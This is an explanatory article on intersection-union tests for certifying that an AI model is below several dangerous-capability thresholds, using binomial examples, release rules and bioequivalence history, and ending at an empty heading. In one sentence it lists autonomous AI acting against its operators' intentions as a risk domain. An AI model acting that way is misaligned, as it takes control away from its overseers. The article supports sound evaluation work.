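# Intersection-union tests for certifying an AI model below several dangerous-capability thresholds

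## What does it mean to certify a model as below several capability thresholds?

Certifying an AI model as below several capability thresholds means declaring, based on tests, that it has none of the dangerous abilities on a list, using a rule that rarely passes a model that has one of them. The intersection-union test is one such rule. A model passes only if it clears each threshold on a separate statistical test. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) apply it to a related problem, checking before release that an updated model has not become worse on any of a set of tasks or user groups. They note that drug trials raise the same issue when a treatment has to meet several requirements together.

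Developers list the dangerous abilities in their safety frameworks, which the leading AI companies have published since late 2023 and which set out in advance what a company will do if a model turns out to have those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its survey, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), found that every member's framework covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system automating AI research or acting against its operators' intentions. Frameworks typically apply two criteria in sequence. The first is a capability threshold, which marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. The developer goes on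 to judge whether safeguards reduce the risk enough only if the model has crossed that threshold. The certificate discussed here concerns only the first step.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares thresholds based on training compute, risk and capability. Training compute is easy to measure but an imperfect proxy for danger, while risk itself (say, the probability of a given number of deaths) is very hard to estimate for frontier AI. Capability thresholds fall between the two and are the most common type. The brief gives the example of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers mostly word their thresholds in prose like this, but a statistical test needs a number. Here, a capability threshold therefore means a success rate on a defined population of tasks, and the evaluator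 has to show that the model's rate is below it.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers' assessments focus on whether a model has any of the capabilities named in advance. Certification is therefore a joint problem, because a single dangerous capability disqualifies an otherwise harmless model.

### Observed rates and true rates

A test item is a single task with a yes-or-no outcome. *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking tests, has 40 items from four capture-the-flag competitions. For each item, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from 2025, solved 7 of the 40 items (17.5%) when allowed ten attempts at each.

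That figure describes only those 40 challenges, and an attacker would bring others. Whether the model is below a threshold depends on how often it would succeed across the whole population of similar tasks, of which the 40 are at best a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases a statistical treatment of AI evaluations on this idea, supposing that the questions in a test are drawn at random from an unseen "super-population" of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, similarly separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because a different draw of questions would have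 given a different score.

The uncertainty is often large enough to matter. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, reports that in a re-analysis of a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Let $p_j$ be the model's true success rate on the population of tasks for capability $j$, and let $c_j$ be the threshold for that capability. The evaluator gives the model $n_j$ items and counts $X_j$ successes, so the observed rate is $\hat p_j = X_j/n_j$. The true rate is defined for a fixed model and a fixed procedure, which includes the prompts, tools and number of attempts per item. If the model gets ten attempts instead of one, $p_j$ goes up even though the model has not changed.

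Evaluators usually treat the items as independent trials with the same probability of success, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) do in the simplest setting of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. This assumption can fail badly. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error (the typical distance between an observed score and the true one) was about three times the value calculated assuming independence. Ten answers to the same question also do not count as ten items.

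The running example is a developer who wants to certify a model as below threshold on three capabilities: cyber, biology and autonomy. Each capability has its own set of 40 independent items, with no items shared between sets, and every threshold $c_j$ is 20%. The developer will accept a 5% chance of certifying a model that is actually at or above a threshold. The 20% and 5% are illustrative. Forty items is realistic because Cybench has 40, and Bowyer and colleagues list several other current benchmarks with fewer than a hundred items per task.

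### The exact test for one threshold

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluator rejects only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. For cyber alone, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold, $p_1 \ge 0.20$, and the alternative hypothesis is that it is below, $p_1 < 0.20$. The evaluator can certify the model as below the cyber threshold if they reject the null hypothesis.

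Factories do something similar when they compare a defect rate with a prescribed limit. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page of its engineering handbook, gives an example in which 26 of 200 wafers are defective and the limit is 10%. The excess is too small to reject the claim that the process meets the limit, but according to the page, the process may still be worse than that. The same caution applies here with the hypotheses reversed. A model that is not certified as below the threshold may still be safe, and 40 items may be too few to establish it.

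To decide, the evaluator needs a critical value, or cut-off: the largest number of successes that still counts as clearing the threshold. The number of successes in 40 independent items follows the binomial distribution, so for a cut-off $k$ the chance of clearing is

$$P(X_1 \le k) = \sum_{x=0}^{k} \binom{40}{x}\, p_1^{\,x}\,(1-p_1)^{40-x}.$$

The chance of wrongly clearing the model depends on its true rate $p_1$, which nobody knows. The null hypothesis is composite because it covers many possible values of $p_1$, here every rate from 20% to 100%, and each value gives its own chance of error. The size of the test is the highest of these chances (strictly their supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds). The level is a stated ceiling on the size, 5% in the example.

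With one capability, we only need to check the cut-off at a true success rate of exactly 20%, the lowest rate in the null. To see why, we can give each item a random number between 0 and 1 and say that the model succeeds whenever the number falls below $p_1$. Raising $p_1$ can turn failures into successes but never the reverse, so it can only make a low count of successes less likely. A wrong clearance is therefore most likely at 20%, which statisticians call the least favourable case. A cut-off that is strict enough there is strict enough for every more capable model too.

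At a true rate of 20%, the model would solve 8 items on average. The probability of no successes is about 0.01%, of one 0.13%, of two 0.65% and of three 2.05%, which add up to 2.8%. Four successes have a probability of 4.7%, which would bring the total to 7.6%, above the 5% ceiling, so the cut-off is 3. The size of the test is 2.8%, well below its 5% level, because the number of successes is always whole and no cut-off gives exactly 5%.

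| True success rate | Chance of at most 3 successes in 40 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 0.06% |

In the table's 20% row and the rows below it, the entries are probabilities of error. In the rows above, they are the test's power, the probability that a model truly below the threshold passes the test. A model at half the threshold passes less than half the time. This is a serious drawback, and its size depends heavily on the number of items.

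The same test can be stated with a p-value, which is the probability, in the least favourable case, of a count at or below the observed one. The model clears the threshold if the p-value is at most 5%. Zhang and colleagues state that a p-value is valid if, when the null is true, the chance of a p-value at or below $t$ is no more than $t$, for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Llama 4 Maverick's 7 successes in 40 would give a p-value of about 44% against a 20% threshold. Its observed rate is below 20%, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would get 7 or fewer successes nearly half the time.

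This is an exact binomial test, called exact because its cut-off comes from the binomial distribution itself. Many evaluators would use a normal approximation instead, and with 40 items the choice matters. The plug-in normal test estimates the standard error from the observed rate, as $\sqrt{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)/40}$, and clears the model if $\hat p_1$ is at least 1.645 standard errors below 20%. Suppose the model solves 4 items. The observed rate is 10%, the estimated standard error is 4.7 percentage points, and the gap to the threshold is 2.1 standard errors, so the model clears. But at a true rate of 20%, the chance of 4 or fewer successes is 7.6%, so the test's real size is about one and a half times its nominal level of 5%.

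The problem is the estimated standard error, which shrinks as the observed rate approaches zero and is zero when the model solves nothing. The handbook's version computes the standard error at the threshold, as $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/40}$, and in this example it gives the same cut-off as the exact test. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, plug-in 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and they describe the failure as worse for smaller sets. They also find exact intervals wider than necessary, and recommend Wilson's approximate method or a Bayesian one. That seems sensible for reporting a score, but a certificate's guarantee has to hold in the worst case, so a method that errs only towards caution is the better choice there.

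### Two thresholds and the shape of the null

With more than one capability, the error to guard against is a false pass, which means certifying a model that is actually at or above at least one threshold. The false-pass rate is the probability of this error over repeated evaluations of the same model, each with freshly drawn items. Zhang and colleagues, who bound a probability of the same form, stress that it is neither the probability that the particular model being evaluated is unsafe nor the proportion of released models that are unsafe. The null hypothesis is now a union because it includes every model that reaches any one of the thresholds.

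Results on different capabilities may also rise and fall together from one evaluation to the next. A covariance matrix records this. Its diagonal holds the variance of each observed rate, and the other entries hold the covariances, which are positive when two rates tend to be high together. For 40 items at a true rate of 20% the variance is $0.2 \times 0.8/40 = 0.004$. If the cyber and autonomy tests had no items in common, and their results were independent, the covariance would be zero. Suppose instead that 20 of the 40 items counted towards both, as a hacking task carried out without human help might. The covariance would then be $20 \times 0.16/40^2 = 0.002$, and the matrix for the two observed rates would be

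$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.004 & 0.002 \\ 0.002 & 0.004 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the two sets shared all 40 items, the two rates would be identical and every entry in the matrix would be 0.004. The matrix would then be singular, meaning it has no inverse. In the running example, the sets are separate and we assume the counts are independent across capabilities, so the off-diagonal entries are zero.

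With two capabilities, every possible model can be plotted as a point in a square, with its true cyber rate on the horizontal axis and its true biology rate on the vertical axis, each running from 0 to 100%. The models that deserve a certificate fill a rectangle at the origin, which here is a smaller square where both rates are under 20%. The null hypothesis covers the rest, an upside-down L made of a band along the top and another down the right-hand side. It includes models that are over the threshold on only one capability, such as an expert hacker that knows no biology, which would be near the bottom right corner.

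The evaluator sees only a pair of counts, not the point itself. A rule with a fixed cut-off for each capability forms a second rectangle at the origin, on the grid of possible counts. With both cut-offs at 3, this rectangle contains 16 of the 1,681 possible pairs.

The false-pass rate varies across the L. At its inner corner, where both true rates are exactly 20%, a model passes both tests with probability 2.8% times 2.8%, or 0.08%. Although this is far below 5%, it doesn't justify relaxing the cut-offs. Raising both to 5 successes would give a false-pass rate of only 2.6% at the corner, but a model with a true cyber rate of 20% and no ability in biology would be certified 16% of the time. It would always pass the biology test, so its chance of certification would equal its chance of passing the relaxed cyber test.

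Cut-offs that keep the false-pass rate at or below 5% at one point of the null can therefore let it exceed 5% at another, and the evaluator does not know which point describes the model. Can cut-offs fixed before the data come in keep the rate at or below 5% everywhere in the L?

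## Which hypothesis must the data reject before a model passes?

With the L-shaped null hypothesis, an evaluator presumes that a model is dangerous until its results show otherwise. The evaluator could instead presume that the model is below every threshold and hold it back only if the results contradict that. Both procedures use the same items and counts, and both can be run at the 5% level. But that level limits only the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, which means passing a dangerous model in the first procedure and holding back one that is below every threshold in the second.

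Rejecting the L-shaped null, or union null, certifies the model, so the test controls the rate of false passes. The intersection null is the hypothesis that every capability is below its threshold. Rejecting it raises an alarm, so this test controls the rate of false alarms about safe models. How often it misses a dangerous model depends on the amount of data and on how dangerous the model is, and the 5% significance level doesn't usefully limit that rate. A stricter level makes misses more common because it requires stronger evidence of danger.

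### Three release rules

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules for deciding whether to release a model. They write them for an updated model that may have lost performance, so the signs below are reversed to suit a dangerous capability, where a high score is the bad outcome. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of the observed rate $\hat p$, let $c$ be the threshold, and let $z = 1.645$, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The model passes if

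$$\begin{aligned}
\text{point estimate:} \quad & \hat p < c \\
\text{no detected harm:} \quad & \hat p - z\sigma \le c \\
\text{certificate:} \quad & \hat p + z\sigma \le c
\end{aligned}$$

The point-estimate rule ignores uncertainty. The no-detected-harm rule blocks a model only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate is above the threshold, which amounts to presuming the model is safe. The certificate rule passes a model only if the upper confidence bound is below the threshold. The running example uses this kind of test.

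For 40 cyber items and a 20% threshold, we can replace the normal approximation with exact binomial cut-offs. The point-estimate rule passes a model with up to 7 successes, and the certificate rule passes one with up to 3. At a true rate of 20%, the probability of 13 or more successes is 4.3%, and the probability of 12 or more is 8.8%. The no-detected-harm rule therefore fails a model only at 13 or more successes and passes one with 12, an observed rate of 30%.

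| True success rate | Point estimate (at most 7) | No detected harm (at most 12) | Certificate (at most 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | 42% |
| 20% | 44% | 96% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 18% | 82% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 58% | 0.06% |

A model that can solve 30% of cyber tasks is well over the threshold, yet the no-detected-harm rule passes it more than half the time. The point-estimate rule passes that model less often, but it passes a model exactly at the threshold about half the time, and adding items does not change that.

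Noisier data make the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass because the margin $z\sigma$ counts in the model's favour. With only 10 items, the alarm needs 5 successes, and a model with a true rate of 30% passes 85% of the time. With a single item, even a success does not raise an alarm, since a model at the threshold would succeed 20% of the time. Every model then passes, including one that could solve every task in the population. A developer could therefore get a pass by testing less. Under the certificate rule, having less data makes passing harder. A model at the threshold has an 11% chance of solving none of 10 items, so even a model that solves none of them cannot pass.

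Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a normal calculation. An updated model's true score has changed by $D = -0.20$, a loss of 20 percentage points, the tolerated loss is $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the standard error is 0.10. The model is therefore 1.5 standard errors beyond the limit. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the chances of release are

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D+\varepsilon}{\sigma}+z\right) = 0.558 \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{D+\varepsilon}{\sigma}-z\right) = 0.00083$$

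under the no-detected-harm rule and the certificate rule respectively. If we double the standard error to 0.20, the chances become 81% and 0.8%. Noise helps the harmful model under both rules, but as it grows without limit the first chance approaches 95% and the second only 5%.

### A simulation with many requirements

In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared the rules when a model has to meet several requirements at once. They use the term "slice" for each task or user group on which the update must not perform worse. Their harmful model's true score falls by 2.2 points on one slice, exceeding the tolerance of 2, and rises by 8 points on every other slice, so any release of this model is an error. In the setting below, they drew 512 examples per slice, each a score difference of plus or minus 20 points, and applied all the rules to the same draws. They repeated this 20,000 times.

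| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact intersection-union test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule becomes more lenient as slices are added because each extra slice is another chance of a false alarm. Keeping the total chance of a false alarm at 5% means testing each of the 32 slices at about 0.16%, so a harmful slice has to look much worse before it is detected.

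The same thing happens in the running example. If each alarm went off at 13 successes, a model just under all three thresholds would set off at least one alarm 12% of the time. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by three raises the trigger for each alarm to 15 successes. A model could then solve 14 of the 40 items (35%) in each of cyber, biology and autonomy and still pass. A model with a true success rate of 30% on cyber and no ability in the other two areas would pass 81% of the time, up from 58% if only cyber were tested.

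The 99.7% figure needs some care, though, because the harmful model exceeds the tolerance by only 0.2 points. Any rule that nearly always passes a model exactly at the limit will also nearly always pass one slightly beyond it, and a larger violation would be easier to catch. The normal calculation is more informative because the model there is far beyond the limit and still passes more than half the time.

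The exact intersection-union test can also fail a safe model, and this becomes more likely as slices are added. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a safe model that improved by 1 point on every slice, it passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32.

Evaluators of AI systems can apply the no-detected-harm rule without noticing. In a red-team evaluation, testers send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies, and they may read a count of zero as proof of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the chance that a model that sometimes complies will still get a count of zero. If a model complies with one harmful request in a thousand, it has a 73.1% chance of producing no harmful output on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public test set. Getting that chance below 5% takes at least 2,995 prompts, and the largest set in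 the paper's review has 2,100. For a true rate of one in a hundred, 299 prompts are enough. A count of zero on StrongREJECT can therefore certify a model against a limit of 1% but not against a limit of 0.1%. Before treating a count of zero as a certificate, the evaluator has to name a limit and check that a model at that limit would rarely get that count.

### How drug regulation reached the same formulation

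Drug regulators had to settle the same question for generic medicines. The manufacturer of a generic has to show that it is bioequivalent to the original drug, meaning that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream. The two will never match exactly, so the regulator sets limits on the difference between the average amounts they deliver.

The appropriate null hypothesis appears as early as 1959 in Erich Lehmann's textbook *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, which discusses how to check whether the proportion of an ingredient in a drug meets its specification. Lehmann's null hypothesis is that the proportion lies outside the required limits, so the test controls the risk of declaring the drug satisfactory when it is not.

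Practice was different for a long time. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes what was then a standard method. Analysts tested the hypothesis that two drugs did not differ at all, and if they could not reject it, they concluded that the drugs were equivalent. Most added a safeguard, the "power approach", which required an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the limit. This stopped the smallest and noisiest studies from passing, so it was better than requiring only that no harm be detected.

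But Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that even with the safeguard, a more precise study can turn a pass into a failure when the estimated difference is the same and well inside the limits. Suppose the limits are plus and minus 20 units and a small study finds a difference of 10. With a standard error of 6, the power approach declares the drugs equivalent. With a standard error of 2, it does not, because the study is precise enough to show that the difference is not zero.

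The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence could also exceed the 5% that many users assumed because they ran the no-difference test at 5%. Schuirmann calculated a maximum of about 6% in a study with 10 degrees of freedom (a measure of how much data there is for estimating the noise) and about 12% in one with 100.

Schuirmann's alternative, the two one-sided tests procedure, splits the null hypothesis into two parts, that the new drug delivers too little and that it delivers too much. The analyst declares equivalence only after rejecting both, each at the 5% level. In the drug example, the difference of 10 units now passes with a standard error of 2 and fails with a standard error of 6. If the standard error is above about 11, no observed difference passes, not even zero, just as no result on 10 items could certify a model in the running example.

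Schuirmann regarded this strictness as a merit. A rival procedure by Walter Hauck and Sharon Anderson used the difference between the two p-values as the overall p-value. A study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which is poor evidence on both sides, would get an overall p-value of 0.04 and pass. Schuirmann objected that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study", and that such a study should have no chance of establishing equivalence. This seems right for dangerous capabilities too, because the developer, who wants the model to pass, often chooses the number of items.

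The two one-sided tests procedure is an intersection-union test with two components. Roger Berger and Stephen Senn give different reasons for accepting it in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*. Berger, who helped develop the general theory, argues from the null hypothesis that a copy of a drug is not equivalent to the original, meaning that their difference on a logarithmic scale is at least 0.22 or at most −0.22. This null is a union of two sets, and rejecting each part at the 5% level gives an overall test with a size of at most 5%. Senn, a medical statistician, thinks the regulator is entitled to separate demonstrations that the copy is strong enough and that it is not too strong.

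Senn's account applies more naturally to AI capabilities, since a developer has to show separately that a model is weak at hacking and weak at biology. But unlike a drug, which cannot be both too weak and too strong, a model can exceed several thresholds at once.

Clinical trials with several required outcomes are a closer comparison. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calls outcomes co-primary endpoints when a drug must succeed on every one. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. A combination vaccine usually has to work against each pathogen it covers. A trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. Some have proposed compensating by testing each endpoint at a 6% or 7% significance level instead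 of 5%. The FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on each outcome, and each one is essential. The same concern is another reason not to relax the cut-offs for a model that must pass several tests.

Designers of medical AI have also begun to use the union null. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) concerns software that watches video of gallbladder surgery and confirms that the surgeon has a clear enough view to cut safely. The null hypothesis is that at least one of several error risks is above a stated limit. These risks include wrongly confirming an inadequate view, with separate checks for videos on which experts disagree and for each country and equipment vendor. The test computes a p-value for each risk and uses the largest, so strong results in one country cannot make up for weak ones in another.

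### When an alarm is the better choice

Presuming a model safe is reasonable when a false alarm is the worse mistake, as it often is in monitoring. A factory that stopped its line whenever it could not prove that the defect rate was within limits would rarely run. In its wafer example, NIST accordingly presumes that the process meets its limit.

Suppose a developer has already released a model and tests it every week on 40 fresh cyber items, to find out whether new tools or prompting techniques have made it more capable. If the model's true success rate is 10%, half the threshold, it would fail under the certificate rule in about 30 weeks of the year, and a developer who withdrew it each time would soon stop testing. An alarm that goes off at 13 or more successes would almost never go off for this model, and would go off about twice a year for a model just below the threshold. However, this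 alarm is slow to detect a real increase. If the model's true rate rose to 30%, the alarm would miss it in 58% of weeks, though repeated testing would probably reveal the change within a month or two.

The case for an alarm is weaker before release. A wrong pass may then be impossible to undo, particularly if the developer publishes the model's weights, whereas a wrong failure leads to extra testing or safeguards that the model did not need. The two rules give different verdicts whenever the evidence is inconclusive. For a single capability in the running example, that means between 4 and 12 successes. Llama 4 Maverick's 7 successes on Cybench are in that range, so its verdict would depend on which hypothesis the evaluator presumed.

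The number of capabilities also affects the two rules differently. When any one of several tests can trigger a conclusion, each added test raises the chance of a false one. The FDA calculates that if success on any single endpoint is enough, and each has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the overall chance is about 7% with three independent endpoints and 22% with ten. Alarms on separate capabilities need stricter cut-offs for the same reason. Co-primary endpoints need no such correction, according to the FDA, because the trial must succeed on all of them.

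## How does an intersection-union test work, and why does it need no correction for the number of thresholds?

In a trial with co-primary endpoints, a drug that is ineffective on one endpoint can succeed overall only if the test of that endpoint gives a false positive. The same reasoning applies to a model that must be shown to be below several capability thresholds. *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) credits the first descriptions of intersection-union tests to Leon Gleser in 1973 and Roger Berger in 1982.

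In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, an earlier version of the 1982 article, Berger (1980) considers a buyer who must decide whether a product meets several standards at once. The buyer wants to limit the "consumer's risk", the chance of accepting a product that misses a standard, which corresponds to the false-pass rate here. Berger thought the method very simple but could not find it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. It is now used widely outside manufacturing, and Berger (2016), in *Intersection-Union Tests*, lists uses such as finding the minimum effective dose of a drug.

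### Building the test

Before testing, the evaluator fixes the item sets, the thresholds and the significance level. Each capability $j$ gets its own null hypothesis, $p_j \ge c_j$, and its own test at the full 5% level. In the running example, each test is the exact binomial test with a cut-off of 3. The model passes only if all three tests reject their null hypotheses.

The test is named for its null hypothesis, which is a union of three sets of models, one for each threshold, and its rejection region, which is the intersection of three sets of results. Statisticians call an alarm a union-intersection test because its null hypothesis is an intersection, and any one of several results is enough to reject it.

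A rule that required clearance on only two of three thresholds would always pass a model that solved every cyber task and nothing else. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, shows that releasing a model once it passes enough of its tests can keep many good models that a stricter rule would reject. But every test in that paper is a noisy measure of the same requirement. Pollanen says that mandatory requirements belong in separate checks, all of which the model must pass.

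Suppose the model solves 3 cyber items, none in biology and 2 in autonomy.

| Capability | Items solved (of 40) | p-value | 95% upper bound on true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3 | 2.8% | 18.3% |
| Biology | 0 | 0.01% | 7.2% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0.8% | 14.9% |

The p-value for the whole certificate is the largest of the three, here 2.8%. The model passes because this is no more than 5%. Its excellent result in biology does not make up for a weaker one in cyber. If it had solved one more cyber item, the largest p-value would have been 7.6% and the model would have failed.

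The last column gives an equivalent way to run the test. For an observed count $x_j$, the upper bound $U_j$ is the true rate at which a count that low or lower has a probability of exactly 5%:

$$P(X_j \le x_j \mid p_j = U_j) = 0.05.$$

Low counts become less likely as the true rate rises, so the p-value is at most 5% exactly when $U_j \le c_j$. The model passes if every upper bound is at or below its threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses the same bound, the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, for harmful outputs. A model that produces no harmful outputs in 520 prompts has an upper bound of 0.57%.

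The binomial distribution does not apply to evaluations that give scores on a scale instead of a yes or no. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which tests whether a data release meets several requirements, starts from any valid upper bound $U(\delta)$, meaning one that falls below the true value with probability at most $\delta$. The p-value is essentially the smallest $\delta$ at which the bound drops below the threshold. An evaluator can therefore use a different kind of test for each capability and still combine them by taking the largest p-value.

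### Why the false-pass rate stays at or below 5%

Suppose a model is at or above at least one threshold. Choose one capability where this is so and call it $j^*$. Let $R_j$ be the event that test $j$ clears the model. A pass requires all three events, so it requires $R_{j^*}$ in particular, and therefore

$$P(R_1 \cap R_2 \cap R_3) \;\le\; P(R_{j^*}) \;\le\; 0.05.$$

The first inequality holds because the three tests cannot all clear the model more often than any one of them does. The second holds because the model is at or above threshold $j^*$, so clearing it there is an error, which that test makes at most 5% of the time. The argument works for every model in the union null and for any number of thresholds. Cut-offs fixed in advance therefore keep the false-pass rate at or below 5% everywhere in the L-shaped region.

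The capability $j^*$ depends on the model's true rates, not on the data. The evaluator need not know which capability it is, because every test has the same 5% limit. If the model exceeds several thresholds, any of those capabilities can be $j^*$. The same steps show that the largest p-value is a valid p-value. It can be at or below $t$ only if the p-value for $j^*$ is also at or below $t$, which happens with probability at most $t$.

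A model must pass every test to be certified, so adding a test cannot make a dangerous model more likely to pass, whereas adding an alarm creates another chance of error. The certificate therefore needs no correction for the number of thresholds.

The proof holds whether or not the three results are independent, because it does not multiply their probabilities. It also holds when their covariance matrix is unknown or singular. Berger illustrates the advantage with an industry standard for upholstery fabric, which set nine requirements, including breaking strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Berger suggested treating four of them as averages and five as proportions of samples that pass a test. A realistic joint model of all nine would be very hard to write down, but a separate test for each is easy. An AI evaluator may face a similar mixture, with hacking tasks that a computer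 checks and biology answers that experts grade.

The component tests may also have different levels. *Most Powerful Tests, Size of Union-Intersection and Intersection-Union Tests, p-Values* (2020), a set of lecture notes, gives the general result that the level of the joint test is the highest of the component levels. A developer most worried about biological misuse could test biology at 1% and the other two capabilities at 5%. The joint test would have a level of 5%, but a model at or above the biology threshold would pass at most 1% of the time.

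Each component test must still be valid, which depends on how the items within a set are related. Zhang and colleagues allow any dependence between slices but assume that the examples within each slice are independent. Suppose the 40 cyber items were really 20 pairs, and the model always either solved both items in a pair or failed both. A model at the threshold would then have a 6.9% chance of solving 3 items or fewer, because this would happen whenever it solved at most one pair. The cyber test would exceed its 5% level, and the joint test could too. The guarantee also applies to one model chosen before the evaluator sees the test data, so it does not cover trying several models on the same items and releasing whichever passes.

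### The least favourable case

The proof gives an upper limit on the false-pass rate. If the rate could never get near that limit, the evaluator could safely loosen the cut-offs. Berger's second theorem gives conditions under which the rate gets arbitrarily close to the limit. Suppose each component test has level $\alpha$. Suppose also that, for one capability, some models at or above the threshold clear its test with probability approaching $\alpha$ and clear the other tests with probability approaching 1. Then the size of the joint test is exactly $\alpha$. Berger and Jason Hsu restated both theorems in 1996 for bioequivalence trials.

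The proof of the second theorem uses a simple inequality. The chance that at least one of three tests fails to clear the model is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing to clear it. Rearranging this gives

$$P(R_1 \cap R_2 \cap R_3) \;\ge\; P(R_1) + P(R_2) + P(R_3) - 2.$$

If the first probability on the right approaches $\alpha$ and the other two approach 1, the right-hand side approaches $\alpha$. By the first theorem, the size can't exceed $\alpha$, so it equals $\alpha$.

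In the running example, the worst case is a model with a true rate of 20% in cyber and zero in biology and autonomy, so only the cyber test can stop it. Its chance of a false pass is 2.8%, which is the size of the joint test. Each binomial test on its own also has a size of 2.8%, below the 5% level, so combining the tests does not widen the gap.

Berger points out that an unacceptable product is hard to catch when it barely misses a single standard and does very well on the rest, whereas one that misses many standards is easy to recognise. For AI, the harder case is therefore a narrow specialist, such as a model that designs proteins but cannot write software, rather than a model at all three thresholds.

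Relaxing the cut-offs on the assumption that a model is at every threshold raises the false-pass rate for specialist models more with three capabilities than with two. If results are independent, cut-offs of 6 would give a false-pass rate of only 2.3% for a model at 20% on all three capabilities. But a specialist at 20% in cyber and zero elsewhere would pass 29% of the time, compared with 16% in the two-capability case.

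The second theorem does not cover requirements with finite limits on both sides, such as Berger's requirement that a fabric shrink by no more than 5% and stretch by no more than 2%. In that case, no test of level $\alpha$ passes even an ideal fabric with a probability approaching 1. Dangerous-capability thresholds avoid this problem because they have a limit on one side only. A known link between capabilities would be a more relevant exception. If no model with a 20% rate on one capability could have a rate below 10% on the others, the false-pass rate with independent results would never exceed 0.5%, which would be an argument for looser cut-offs. Such a link is plausible for general-purpose models, but the developer would have to establish it for the model under test, and a specialist model might not have it.

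### How dependence changes the false-pass rate

The limit holds however the results depend on each other, but the false-pass rate can vary widely below it. The table shows this rate for several models that have reached the cyber threshold. In the last column, the evaluator makes the results as dependent as possible by using one random number for the first item of every set, another for the second, and so on. The model succeeds on an item if the number is below its true success rate for that set.

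| True rates (cyber, biology, autonomy) | False-pass rate, independent results | False-pass rate, fully dependent results |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.0023% | 2.8% |
| 20%, 20%, 0% | 0.08% | 2.8% |
| 20%, 10%, 10% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 20%, 5%, 5% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 20%, 0%, 0% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With full dependence, a model that clears the cyber test also clears the other two, because its counts on them can't be higher. The extra tests then don't protect against a lucky result in cyber. When all three true rates are 20%, the three counts are always equal, so the joint test gives the same result as any one of the tests alone.

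Partial overlap gives an intermediate probability. If two capabilities are both at 20% and 20 of the 40 items count towards both, the model has a 0.5% chance of clearing both tests. The evaluator does not need any of these figures to set the cut-offs.

Pollanen shows that multiplying error rates as if tests were independent can be very misleading. In one calculation, a flawed model has a 30% chance of passing each of 20 tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all of them is about 1 in 29 billion. If the scores underlying the pass or fail results have a correlation of 0.3, the chance is about 1 in 1,100, some 27 million times higher. It is still far below 30%, as the first theorem requires.

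Pollanen averages over many flawed models, and the correlation arises partly because some flaws are better hidden than others. For a single fixed model tested on separate sets of items, independence is easier to defend, although a shared grader could still link the results. A developer who quoted 0.0023% as the certificate's error rate would be assuming that the results are independent and that a dangerous model is at all three thresholds. Neither assumption is safe, so the figure to quote is the 5% limit, or 2.8% if the exact binomial assumptions hold.

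Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 slices under three degrees of dependence, in which none, half or all of the examples shared a random number across slices. The exact test released the harmful model less than 5% of the time in each case. They note that the guarantee comes from the theorem, since three settings could not cover every form of dependence.

Dependence between the test results can make a safe model more likely to pass. A model with a true rate of 5% on every capability clears each test with a probability of 86%. It clears all three 64% of the time if the results are independent, and 86% of the time if the counts always coincide. Evaluators who want to know how often safe models will pass therefore need to consider dependence, even though the false-pass guarantee does not require it.

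### What a Bonferroni correction would cost

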